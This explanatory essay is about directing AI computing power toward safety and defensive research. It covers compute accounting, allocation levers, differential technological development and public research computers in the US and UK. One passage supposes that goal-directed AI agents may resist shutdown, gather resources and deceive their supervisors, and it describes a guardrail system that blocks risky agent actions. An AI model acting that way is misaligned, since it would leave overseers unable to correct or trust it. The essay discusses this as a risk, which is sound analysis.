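# Directing Computing Power to AI Safety and Defensive Research

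## What it means to allocate compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. The largest AI developers want more of these chips than they can get, so someone has to decide how to use the available ones. Developers can use them to train a more capable model, answer customers' questions, or study why the current model misbehaves. As a strategy for AI safety, allocating compute means influencing that decision in favour of safety research and defensive technology (tools that protect society when AI fails or is misused). The reasoning behind it, called differential technological development, is that risk-reducing technologies should arrive before risky ones.

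### Operations, chip-hours and a common unit

The smallest unit of compute is the operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large models need so many operations that people write the totals as powers of ten. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, mentions a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations for training. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform in a second. The H100, a widely used AI processor from the American company Nvidia, has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. At that rate, one H100 performs about 7 × 10^18 operations in an hour, and 10^26 operations would take about 14 million chip-hours, or six days on 100,000 chips. Real training takes longer because chips rarely sustain their peak and often work in slower, more precise formats.

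Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, which makes it a practical unit for a budget because the records already exist. But chips differ in speed, and a large developer may use several generations of Nvidia processors alongside Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The research institute Epoch AI therefore converts everything into H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. One of Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as about two thirds of an H100. Without this conversion, a company that had promised a fifth of its chips to safety research could meet the promise with its oldest, least powerful chips.

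Outsiders usually have to infer how many H100-equivalents a company has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates this for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at the end of 2024. Press reports of Anthropic's cloud bills imply that it was then spending about $3.58 billion a year. At an assumed $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, that pays for roughly 209,000 H100-equivalents for a full year. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 145,000 to 298,000, and the other estimates of this kind are not much more precise.

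AI chips are used for two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training processes huge quantities of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the model performs better. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Inference for customers needs constant internet traffic, while training mostly reads data stored nearby, so Heim and colleagues expect a data-centre operator to be able to draw some conclusions about which is running without seeing the work itself. Developers also run their own models internally, to write code, produce training data and test for dangerous behaviour.

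### Three uses, one stock of chips

For questions of allocation, the purpose of the work matters more than its technical type. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a laboratory's compute into three shares: x for capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods; s for safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm; and i for serving customers. The constraint is

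x + s + i = 1.

Each unit of compute goes to one use, so a larger share for safety has to come out of capability research or serving customers. Gan's reference case assumes that capability research gets 50 percent, safety 5 percent and customers 45 percent. These figures are not measurements of any company.

The equation captures what separates compute from the other ingredients of AI. Any number of laboratories can use the same published algorithm or dataset at once, but only one user can use a given chip-hour, which makes compute what economists call a rivalrous good. A laboratory can buy more chips over a few years, but in the short run it mostly has what it ordered earlier. In a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool", which it can shift between serving customers, its own internal work, research and building new models. According to Tom's Hardware's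 *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has consistently had more customer demand than compute to meet it.

The same filing, a prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares, gives a rare look at how a company divides its compute spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of that, and free access to Claude perhaps another 7 percent. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Revenue over the period was $16.3 billion, almost seven dollars for each dollar spent on serving paying customers. This average gives an idea of the revenue a company forgoes when it takes chips from customers while demand exceeds supply, though the next customer may well bring in less.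 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the split at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was closer to half research and half inference in 2025. Neither breakdown separates safety research from capability research. Companies began to publish figures for that only in July 2026.

Part of the reason is that safety and capabilities research overlap. A safety project can produce a technique that also makes models more capable, which Gan calls a capability spillover. The pool of compute is also not fully fungible. Cloud partners such as Microsoft and Amazon run some OpenAI and Anthropic models on their own services, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Whether these chips are counted changes the estimates for the two companies by around 10 to 25 percent.

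A promise of "10 percent for safety" could mean 10 percent of a company's computing power as it grows, or 10 percent of what the company had on a fixed date. A fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total as the company adds chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. Ten percent of the 2023 total would have been about 0.6 percent of the 2025 total.

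### The levers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to use compute in governance: visibility, enforcement and allocation. Visibility means using compute to learn who is developing what, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs. Enforcement means using control over chips to make people follow the rules, for instance by selling only chips that cannot be linked into very large clusters. Allocation means moving computing power among users and projects, which changes which AI systems people build and in what order.

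Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" broadly, to include export controls, which shift chips between countries, and measures to change the pace of the whole field. Steering compute toward safety and defence is a narrower aim, and the methods for it differ mainly in how much companies would have to do.

A government can build or rent a large computer and give researchers time on it. This is the most familiar method, and Sastry and colleagues treat public supercomputers as the standard example of allocation. A government can also subsidise access to commercial chips, or a company can donate it. The subsidy may pay for training, or for inference so that network defenders can run a strong model at little cost.

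A company can voluntarily pledge a share of its compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI far more capable than people. A law or binding agreement can instead require a compute floor, which is a minimum share for a stated use such as safety research, or a compute cap, which is a maximum share for capability research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed minimum shares for both customers and transparent safety research.

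Taxes and rewards change the price of compute. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. A government could also make compute cheaper for developers who do more safety work.

Sastry and colleagues also describe a more interventionist option, a "compute reserve", in which a government or group of governments buys most of the newest chips at market price and then resells them or leases time on them. At a six-monthly review, the reserve might fill only half of each order, and it could let less risky projects use the chips it held back. They warn that chip prices would probably rise, the held chips would lose value as better ones appeared, and a few officials would have great power over the industry. Their report explores these mechanisms without endorsing them, and its authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about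 which would be desirable.

A simpler objection also applies to the milder levers: if the aim is more safety research, researchers could be given money instead of chips and choose for themselves what to buy. Many economists prefer cash to help in kind, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. One answer is that rich companies often outbid universities and non-profit groups for a limited supply of chips, though a large enough grant would solve that too. I think a better answer is that a company's own chips are not for sale to a grant-holder, and only a pledge or a rule can redirect them. In either case, compute achieves little without skilled people to use it.

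### Who has the chips, and which levers reach them

The companies that own AI compute are not always the ones that use it. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use and rent it from the cloud companies.

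In September 2026 Epoch AI published its estimates of use, for five leading American developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
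| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the shakiest, because neither parent company discloses how much of its fleet its AI laboratory gets.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably had less than half. These shares are uncertain partly because new chips take time to install, so the operational total is uncertain too. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The September medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million,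 which is 38 percent of the larger figure and 51 percent of the smaller. Less than half remains the better guess, though the share may be close to half if installation was slow.

The other half or so goes to work that seldom comes up in debates about AI safety. Meta and Google use many chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Smaller developers train their own language models, and other firms run freely downloadable ones. Image generation, biology and robotics also use some of this computing power.

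This division limits what each lever can do. A pledge or required share that binds the leading laboratories covers less than half of the world's compute, though they develop their most capable models on that part. Such a rule also has to apply to the user of the chips. A rule for owners would make Amazon and Microsoft responsible for work that Anthropic and OpenAI direct, and a new contract could change who was responsible. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 processors that SpaceX had previously used for its own laboratory.

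Subsidies can pay for rented compute, and the rental market is large, since about half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business. But part of that half already goes to Anthropic, and a university with a voucher faces the same wait as other customers. A public computer avoids that wait once it is running, but does not change how companies allocate their own compute. A tax on chip sales would be the broadest of these measures because it would apply equally to chips used for advertising and chips used to train frontier models. To tax the two differently, the tax authority would need to know how each chip was used after the sale.

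OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute is also growing. It roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's deliberately naive projection is that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start from 20 percent and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. The chip industry may be unable to sustain that pace. If it can, rules for a handful of laboratories would eventually cover most of the world's AI compute.

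## 2002–2024: The case for developing protective technology first

The idea that protective technology should be developed first is older than the AI industry to which people now apply it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named it "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity might destroy itself. He included badly programmed machine intelligence but ranked it below bacteria-sized self-replicating robots. His reasoning does not depend on which technology is dangerous, so later authors could apply it to AI with few changes.

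### The order of inventions

Bostrom argues that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. Some bans, such as the one on ozone-destroying chemicals, do enough good even when a few people break them. But a ban on robots that can copy themselves in the wild would fail if it had any gap, because a single release could be fatal. Governments and funders have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over which comes first. Bostrom concludes that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

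The order matters because people are exposed to a weapon until a defence against it arrives. Suppose attackers will have a weapon in year five and the defence will be ready in year eight. Bringing the defence forward by two years cuts the exposure from three years to one, and so does delaying the weapon by two years. A discovery that brings both forward by two years leaves the exposure at three. Bostrom calls such developments neutral for security, unless a country he would consider responsible makes them. Safety research that also makes AI more capable likewise helps only if it brings protection forward by more than it brings the danger forward.

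In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that by turning funding on or off, a funder can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. Allocating chips can have the same effect on projects that need them.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg discusses a stronger form of the premise about bans, which Bostrom called the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If that is true, policy can change only the timing of each capability, but timing can still matter a great deal. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, which would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

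The historical record on bans is more mixed than Bostrom assumes. Sandberg finds plenty of failures, such as the American attempt in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption, which anyone could copy as computer code. But a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has largely held, and controls on materials and equipment have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective, but they tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, and when a single body could make and enforce the decision.

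The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, also thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. He writes that a lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so costly to develop that nobody developed them, even without a law against them. This criticism is consistent with the principle, since slowing dangerous technology was always half of it, but it weakens the claim that protective technology is the only practical option.

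### Safety, defence and substitution

Bostrom's division into dangerous and beneficial technologies is too coarse to guide a budget. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposed a finer one. Its model was climate policy, in which governments supported low-emission energy to displace fossil fuels. A risk-increasing technology causes gradual harm or makes a catastrophe possible. Of the three protective classes, a safety technology modifies the risky technology, a defensive technology reduces the danger without modifying it, and a substitute provides similar benefits at lower risk.

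| Class | Example from climate change | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Coal power station | Autonomous agent that may pursue harmful goals |
| Safety | Carbon capture at the power station | Training that makes the agent follow its instructions |
| Defensive | Sea wall | Software patches that block the agent's attacks |
| Substitute | Solar panels | AI that answers questions without acting |

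The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Sandberg, who worked on the classification with Sandbrink, counts seat belts as defensive because they don't change the car's basic technology, but one could equally call them a modification of the car.

Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is useful in practice only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. Solar power is the best evidence that people can change a technology's timing. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, according to Sandberg. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price to about 11 percent of its starting level, so early buyers made panels cheaper for later ones. Sandberg considers the Manhattan and Apollo projects worse models, because a superpower in an arms race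 spent a noticeable part of its budget on each. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, keeps both conditions but renames the approach.

Substitution is the least familiar of these ideas in AI, where most proposals aim to make a given system safer or to protect people from it. The best-known proposal for a substitute is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Sastry's co-authors, and his colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would replace autonomous agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. One part of Scientist AI would produce theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer as a probability. A chemist might ask which molecules are likely to block a certain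 protein, and why, and then decide what to do with the answer.

The safety case depends on the system having no goals. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it succeed, and it may also have a reason to deceive its supervisors. A system that only estimates what is true would have no such reason, if developers can build one without goals. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will do harm and block the action if the chance is too high. In that role, it would work alongside the agent instead of replacing it.

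A user could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve some aim, feeding the answer to a program that carries it out, and repeating. A second difficulty is that a substitute for agents reduces risk only if people choose it. Customers pay for agents because agents finish work without supervision, whereas Scientist AI would leave people to carry out the work. To compete, it would have to be very good at everything else, which probably means training it with compute on the scale of the leading agents. Such a substitute may be among the protective AI projects that need the most chips.

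### Defensive acceleration

For two decades this discussion stayed mostly within academic philosophy and a small community concerned with catastrophic risk. It reached a wider public in November 2023 through a 10,000-word essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a recent manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen praised rapid technological progress.

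In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) accepts much of the case for developing technology quickly, because he thinks technology has mostly improved human life and delaying it does great harm. He makes an exception for AI, which he considers fundamentally different from earlier technologies and worth unusual care. But he distrusts many plans for exercising that care, and objects to those that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication) and rely on them to use it wisely. He proposes speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, with a preference for those that work without a central authority. He calls this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

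Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly on power. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it would make rules easier to enforce, and he argued that in an extreme case a coalition might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate. Buterin sees concentrated power as one of the dangers. A programme that gives many independent researchers time on chips therefore fits his version of the principle, but the compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues describe fits it badly, even if the officials in charge favour safety.

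Buterin is also optimistic because later technology has often repaired the damage done by earlier technology, such as smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. Critics replied that each of those problems had existed for years before anyone solved it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might leave no time for a repair. That is a fair criticism of his optimism, but it strengthens the case for having the protection ready beforehand.

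### Why compute is a usable lever

None of these texts explains how a government would actually speed up one kind of AI research and leave another alone. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues offered compute as a means. Compute has four properties that make it easier to direct than data or algorithms:

- Large AI projects are detectable, because they use thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power.
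- Compute is excludable. The owner of a chip can refuse to let someone use it, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone.
- It is quantifiable, so a funder can grant a certain number of chip-hours and check how many the recipient used.
- A few companies dominate key steps in making AI chips, so a small number of agreements can affect most of the supply.

Nielsen illustrates how much that concentration can matter with the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. In 2018, the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks copying ASML's technology might take a competitor well over a decade.

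These properties also place frontier AI within an exception that Bostrom made in 2002. He called watertight bans exceedingly difficult for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. The most capable AI models currently need very large plants. They meet Sandberg's condition about visible facilities but not the one about demand, because a great many people want them.

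Sastry and colleagues list four ways of allocating compute, which would affect the order of inventions differently. The most direct is to give compute to beneficial AI projects so that they advance faster than others, which applies Bostrom's principle to chips. Governments could also redistribute compute within and between countries. This would change who develops AI, but it would change the order of inventions only if the new users chose different projects. A third option is to change the overall pace of AI. Slowing it would delay useful and dangerous systems alike, and would reduce the exposure only if protective work continued during the delay. Finally, several countries could pool their compute in a joint project. This might weaken the incentive to race, but it would also concentrate power, which Buterin fears and which Sastry and colleagues count among the risks of using compute for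 governance.

The case for giving compute to protective projects depends on a market failure. Bostrom describes reducing existential risk as a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A company can charge for answers from a chatbot, but a university that finds a way to detect deception in AI models cannot charge everyone who is safer as a result. So the company can bid for chips based on the revenue it expects, while the university's bid is limited by its grant. At the rental price that Epoch AI assumed for 2024, a grant of $1 million pays for about 59 H100-equivalents for a year, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic was renting. Companies will usually outbid academics and non-profit groups, even where the latter's work is worth more to society.

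### What happens as algorithms improve

Control over compute becomes less effective as algorithms and chips improve, which makes protective technology more important. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and better chips make each operation cheaper. Sastry and colleagues name both as limits on what control over compute can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that together they halve the number of chips needed for a given capability every year. A model that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 3,100 after five years and fewer than 100 after ten. Governments can watch a cluster of 100,000 chips, but they would find it much harder to watch every group in the world that owns 100.

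Sastry and colleagues also recommend that rules on compute exempt small-scale users, mainly to limit the damage to privacy and ordinary business. The compute needed for a dangerous capability eventually falls low enough to be exempt. Some specialised models may be dangerous and need little compute from the start, so restrictions on chips offer little protection against them.

The largest developers will usually reach a general capability first, and others will follow as costs fall. Defenders can use the interval to prepare. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, for instance, they can find and repair those flaws before attackers have a similar model. Restrictions on compute can lengthen the interval, but somebody still has to devote chips and people to this work before it ends.

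### Attack, defence and the problem of choosing

A funder who wants to put protective technology first must know which technologies are protective, and Nielsen doubts that the category is clear enough for this. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though seemingly defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Some people Nielsen has talked to find it obvious that connecting brains to computers would help humans keep up with AI, while others find it obvious that companies or governments could use such devices to dominate people. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it only to his own side.

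In 2002 Bostrom applied the principle to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and placed it among the technologies to accelerate. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could speed up defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that this holds only if superintelligence helps defence more than attack, and he suspects that few people now would count building it as a protective project. Sandberg reports that people still make a more cautious version of the argument, in which each year without safe, powerful AI carries its own risk if other technologies already endanger the world.

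The usual answer is that foresight is unreliable but often possible. Sandberg thinks it is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress is incremental, or when the technology spreads slowly. Physicists could tell long before 1945 that a nuclear weapon would be far more destructive than a conventional one. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer. Design can also reduce the danger. *Beyond defensive technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of landmines that switch themselves off after a time. A label such as "defensive" is therefore not enough to decide how to allocate compute. A model that finds software flaws protects people if defenders get it first and have time to act, so a funder has to set conditions on access as well as choose the project.

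Even with good definitions, officials may choose badly. Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev in the 1960s that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. A committee that allocates chip-hours can similarly miss the value or danger of an AI project.

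Sandberg's remedy is to have many evaluators. If each of n funders independently has a probability p of supporting a project, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten funders each independently have a 20 percent chance of backing a good project, it has an 89 percent chance of finding support, compared with 20 percent if there is only one funder. But having more funders also makes it more likely that a harmful project gets backed. If each of the ten has only a 5 percent chance of backing it by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent. Many independent funders therefore work well for projects whose worst outcome is wasted compute, such as a new method for checking software. For research that could help attackers, funders need to share what they know before any of them goes ahead. Nielsen similarly asks for diverse, independent evaluations, repeated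 over time because a project that looks protective at first may not remain so.

### Scarce talent and late protection

Compute may be the wrong thing to give. An example in the report by Sastry and colleagues supports this objection. The researchers who developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as others already had, and their skill made the difference. If AI safety mostly lacks ideas of that kind, salaries and training for researchers may do more good than chips.

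Even talented researchers cannot do some safety work without large amounts of compute. A method for controlling a small model may fail on a large one, and the only way to find out is to test it on the large one. According to Sandberg's conditions for a successful technological fix, research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves an existing standard technical core, and less likely when it needs entirely new tools. Extra compute is therefore more likely to help with safety methods that already work at small scale than with problems nobody knows how to start on.

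Protection may also come too late. Bostrom himself thought a destructive self-replicating robot would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. He also described an experiment in which Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive for mice, accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed half of the vaccinated animals. Giving defenders more compute will not close the gap if attackers need far less of it. In such cases the argument depends on its other half, which is to delay the dangerous technology.

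In their 2022 draft, *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and his co-authors argued that the approach may still help late in a harmful technology's spread. Solar power supports this, since it became competitive long after fossil fuels were in use everywhere. But an attack by or with AI could happen much faster than climate change. The claim no longer appears in the abstract of the 2024 version.

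A protective tool can also arrive in time and go unused. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a launch without the right code. Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed the locks for years and that the codes may have been all zeros. He concludes that engineers should build safety in from the start, because people often neglect or work around devices added later.

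Encryption is a more hopeful case. Sufficiently powerful quantum computers will break nearly all the encryption now in use, but cryptographers foresaw this early enough to design replacements. America's National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to deploy them before such a computer exists. The replacements will protect only the organisations that have installed them by then.

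## 2020–2026: Public computers for safety research

Because universities and non-profit groups rarely outbid AI companies for chips, some governments provide computing time. The United States and Britain presented their programmes partly as a way to make AI safer, and have since opened them to much wider uses.

### How researchers get time on a public machine

A government can offer computing time by buying a new machine, as Britain did. It then controls the machine for years, though the chips quickly become outdated. The United States instead pooled time on supercomputers its agencies already funded and asked companies to lend more. Borrowing is faster and cheaper, but the lenders decide how much to offer and can attach conditions.

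Researchers usually apply through a call for proposals. Applicants to the first call of the NAIRR Pilot, the trial version of the American programme, described their project in up to three pages, covering the goal, timetable, team and chip-hours needed. Reviewers judged whether the project fitted the theme, was ready and feasible, and needed a large computer, and whether the team knew how to use one. Successful applicants got computing time to use by a deadline.

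Organisers can favour safety work by making it the theme of a call, so that other proposals rank lower. They can also reserve computing hours for a safety institute, which then does not have to compete for them. A company that lends chips can require borrowers to use them for safety research. Without such a preference, a proposal to detect deception in AI models competes on general merit with proposals from unrelated fields, such as permafrost mapping.

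Ordinary rules can also put some safety research at a disadvantage. The first American call favoured "near-term progress" and expected projects to finish within six months, which works against speculative ideas. It also required all results to be open and publishable, which suits a new method for checking models but not a study of how an attacker could misuse one.

### The American resource

The American programme is called the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR. A 2020 law required the US National Science Foundation, or NSF, to form a task force to study whether such a resource was feasible. The task force, which included experts from government, universities and private organisations, worked from June 2021 to April 2023 and recommended that the government build the resource in phases. A pilot began in January 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI.

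The NAIRR Pilot's first call for research proposals was open until 1 March 2024, according to *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals* (Dillon, 2024). It gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", which included testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret, protecting them from attacks and ensuring that they obey safety guarantees. The theme also included accuracy and privacy, so a project could fit it without addressing any catastrophic risk.

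In May 2024 the pilot chose 35 projects, of which 27 received time on NSF-funded machines and eight on Department of Energy systems, including the Summit supercomputer. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), the projects included work on the safety and security of language models, as well as on permafrost, aquatic science and agricultural pests. The announcement does not break down the projects or their chip-hours by subject.

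A second call opened on the same day and covered a much wider range of research. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, lists 13 focus areas, one of which combines AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. Others include cancer treatment, farming and manufacturing. Projects could now run for 12 months, and reviewers considered applications every month. Universities, non-profit groups and public agencies could apply, and small companies could too if they had federal grants.

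Companies lent much of the additional capacity. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its cloud platform, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. At the rental price that Epoch AI assumed for 2024, this $44 million of computing would rent about 2,600 H100-equivalents for a year, or fewer if the companies valued their contributions at a higher list price.

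OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. That is under 2 percent of the roughly $57 million in contributions for which NSF gives a dollar value. Safety researchers could also apply for the other resources, so their share may have been larger. Anthropic contributed access to Claude for ten researchers to work on climate change.

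The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but the government kept it going. NSF says it had supported over 800 research projects by September. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*, counts about 900 research teams and educators. These totals do not show how much of the work was on safety, although NSF still lists "AI interpretability, security and trust" as one of the programme's four goals.

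On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will coordinate the lenders, run a single website for applications and train users. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award cannot pay for research or new machines, so NAIRR will still depend on chips that others provide.

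Its legal position is also weak. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025) noted that Congress had not fully authorised or funded the programme. In 2026, senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to establish it in law, MeriTalk reported, but the programme still had no permanent status when NSF announced the new centre.

### Isambard-AI and the Alignment Project

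Britain announced its main investment on the first day of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, raised the budget of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) from £100 million to £300 million, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. Anthropic spent about as much, roughly $400 million, on compute and infrastructure every eight days in the first half of 2026.

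Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the larger of AIRR's two original machines and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 processors. Engineers installed the first part in early 2024, and the full system opened to users in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The other machine, Dawn at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips. The government's guidance page, *AI Research Resource* (2026), still listed Dawn in July 2026, but an undated version of the page lists a Cambridge machine called Zenith instead.

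Researchers can apply by several routes. The Gateway route offers up to 10,000 chip-hours for use within three months and suits beginners and small tests, according to the listings site Startup Networks. On the Innovator route, assessors sort proposals into three tiers. Startup Mag reports that the top tier has priority and that a partly random draw can decide which middle-tier projects get time. A draw gives some chance to good projects that the assessors have undervalued. Sandberg would address the same problem by having many funders.

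The government also directs computing time by theme. A November 2025 call, *AIRR Compute Opportunity*, was for AI in science. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The fund's aims are growth, jobs and national security.

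When the government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the new supercomputer. With priority access, the institute doesn't have to compete with medical research or start-ups in every round. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Alam (2025), in a talk for the team that runs Isambard-AI, cites the institute's founding paper when introducing AIRR. There appears to be no public figure for how many hours the institute has used, or for safety's share of AIRR as a whole.

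The institute also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which supports work to make AI systems behave as people intend. Griffin (2026) reports that the project's first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects from more than 800 applications. One grant went to LawZero for Scientist AI, the proposed substitute for autonomous agents. Amazon's cloud division also offers computing credits, so teams don't have to spend their whole grants on chips.

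The average grant is £450,000, enough to rent about 34 H100-equivalents for a year at Epoch AI's 2024 price. That is a tiny fraction of Isambard-AI's computing power, but every project in the scheme is meant to be alignment research.

### CalCompute

California has planned a public cloud computer but has not built it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, mainly requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. One section creates a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027 on the cost, possible funding sources and a process for choosing users and projects.

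CalCompute's legal purpose is to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the law reserves no share of the machine for safety research. The consortium could recommend such a share when it proposes how to choose projects. However, the whole section of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. In May 2026 California Compute, a website about the project, reported that the legislature had not yet done so. In August, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in California's register of official reports, showed no filing.

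A private coalition has also taken the name CalCompute, which makes progress harder to follow. On a crowdfunding site, the coalition describes itself as a non-profit group rather than a government agency, and asks for $3,700 for AI tools and $10,000 for computing to help it write the report. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported on 1 December that a "CalComputer Consortium" was preparing a statewide assessment. It is unclear whether this is the official consortium or the private coalition.

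### Isambard-AI beside a company's cluster

Slides published by STFC, a British research council, give Isambard-AI a speed of more than 21 × 10^18 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Dividing by the H100's rated peak gives about 10,600 H100-equivalents, almost twice the number of processors in the machine. The discrepancy probably comes from a technique that skips some multiplications by zero. It doubles the rated peak, but few training runs use it. Each of the machine's GH200 processors contains one H100-generation chip with the same peak as an H100 when neither uses the technique, so the fair figure is about 5,448 H100-equivalents.

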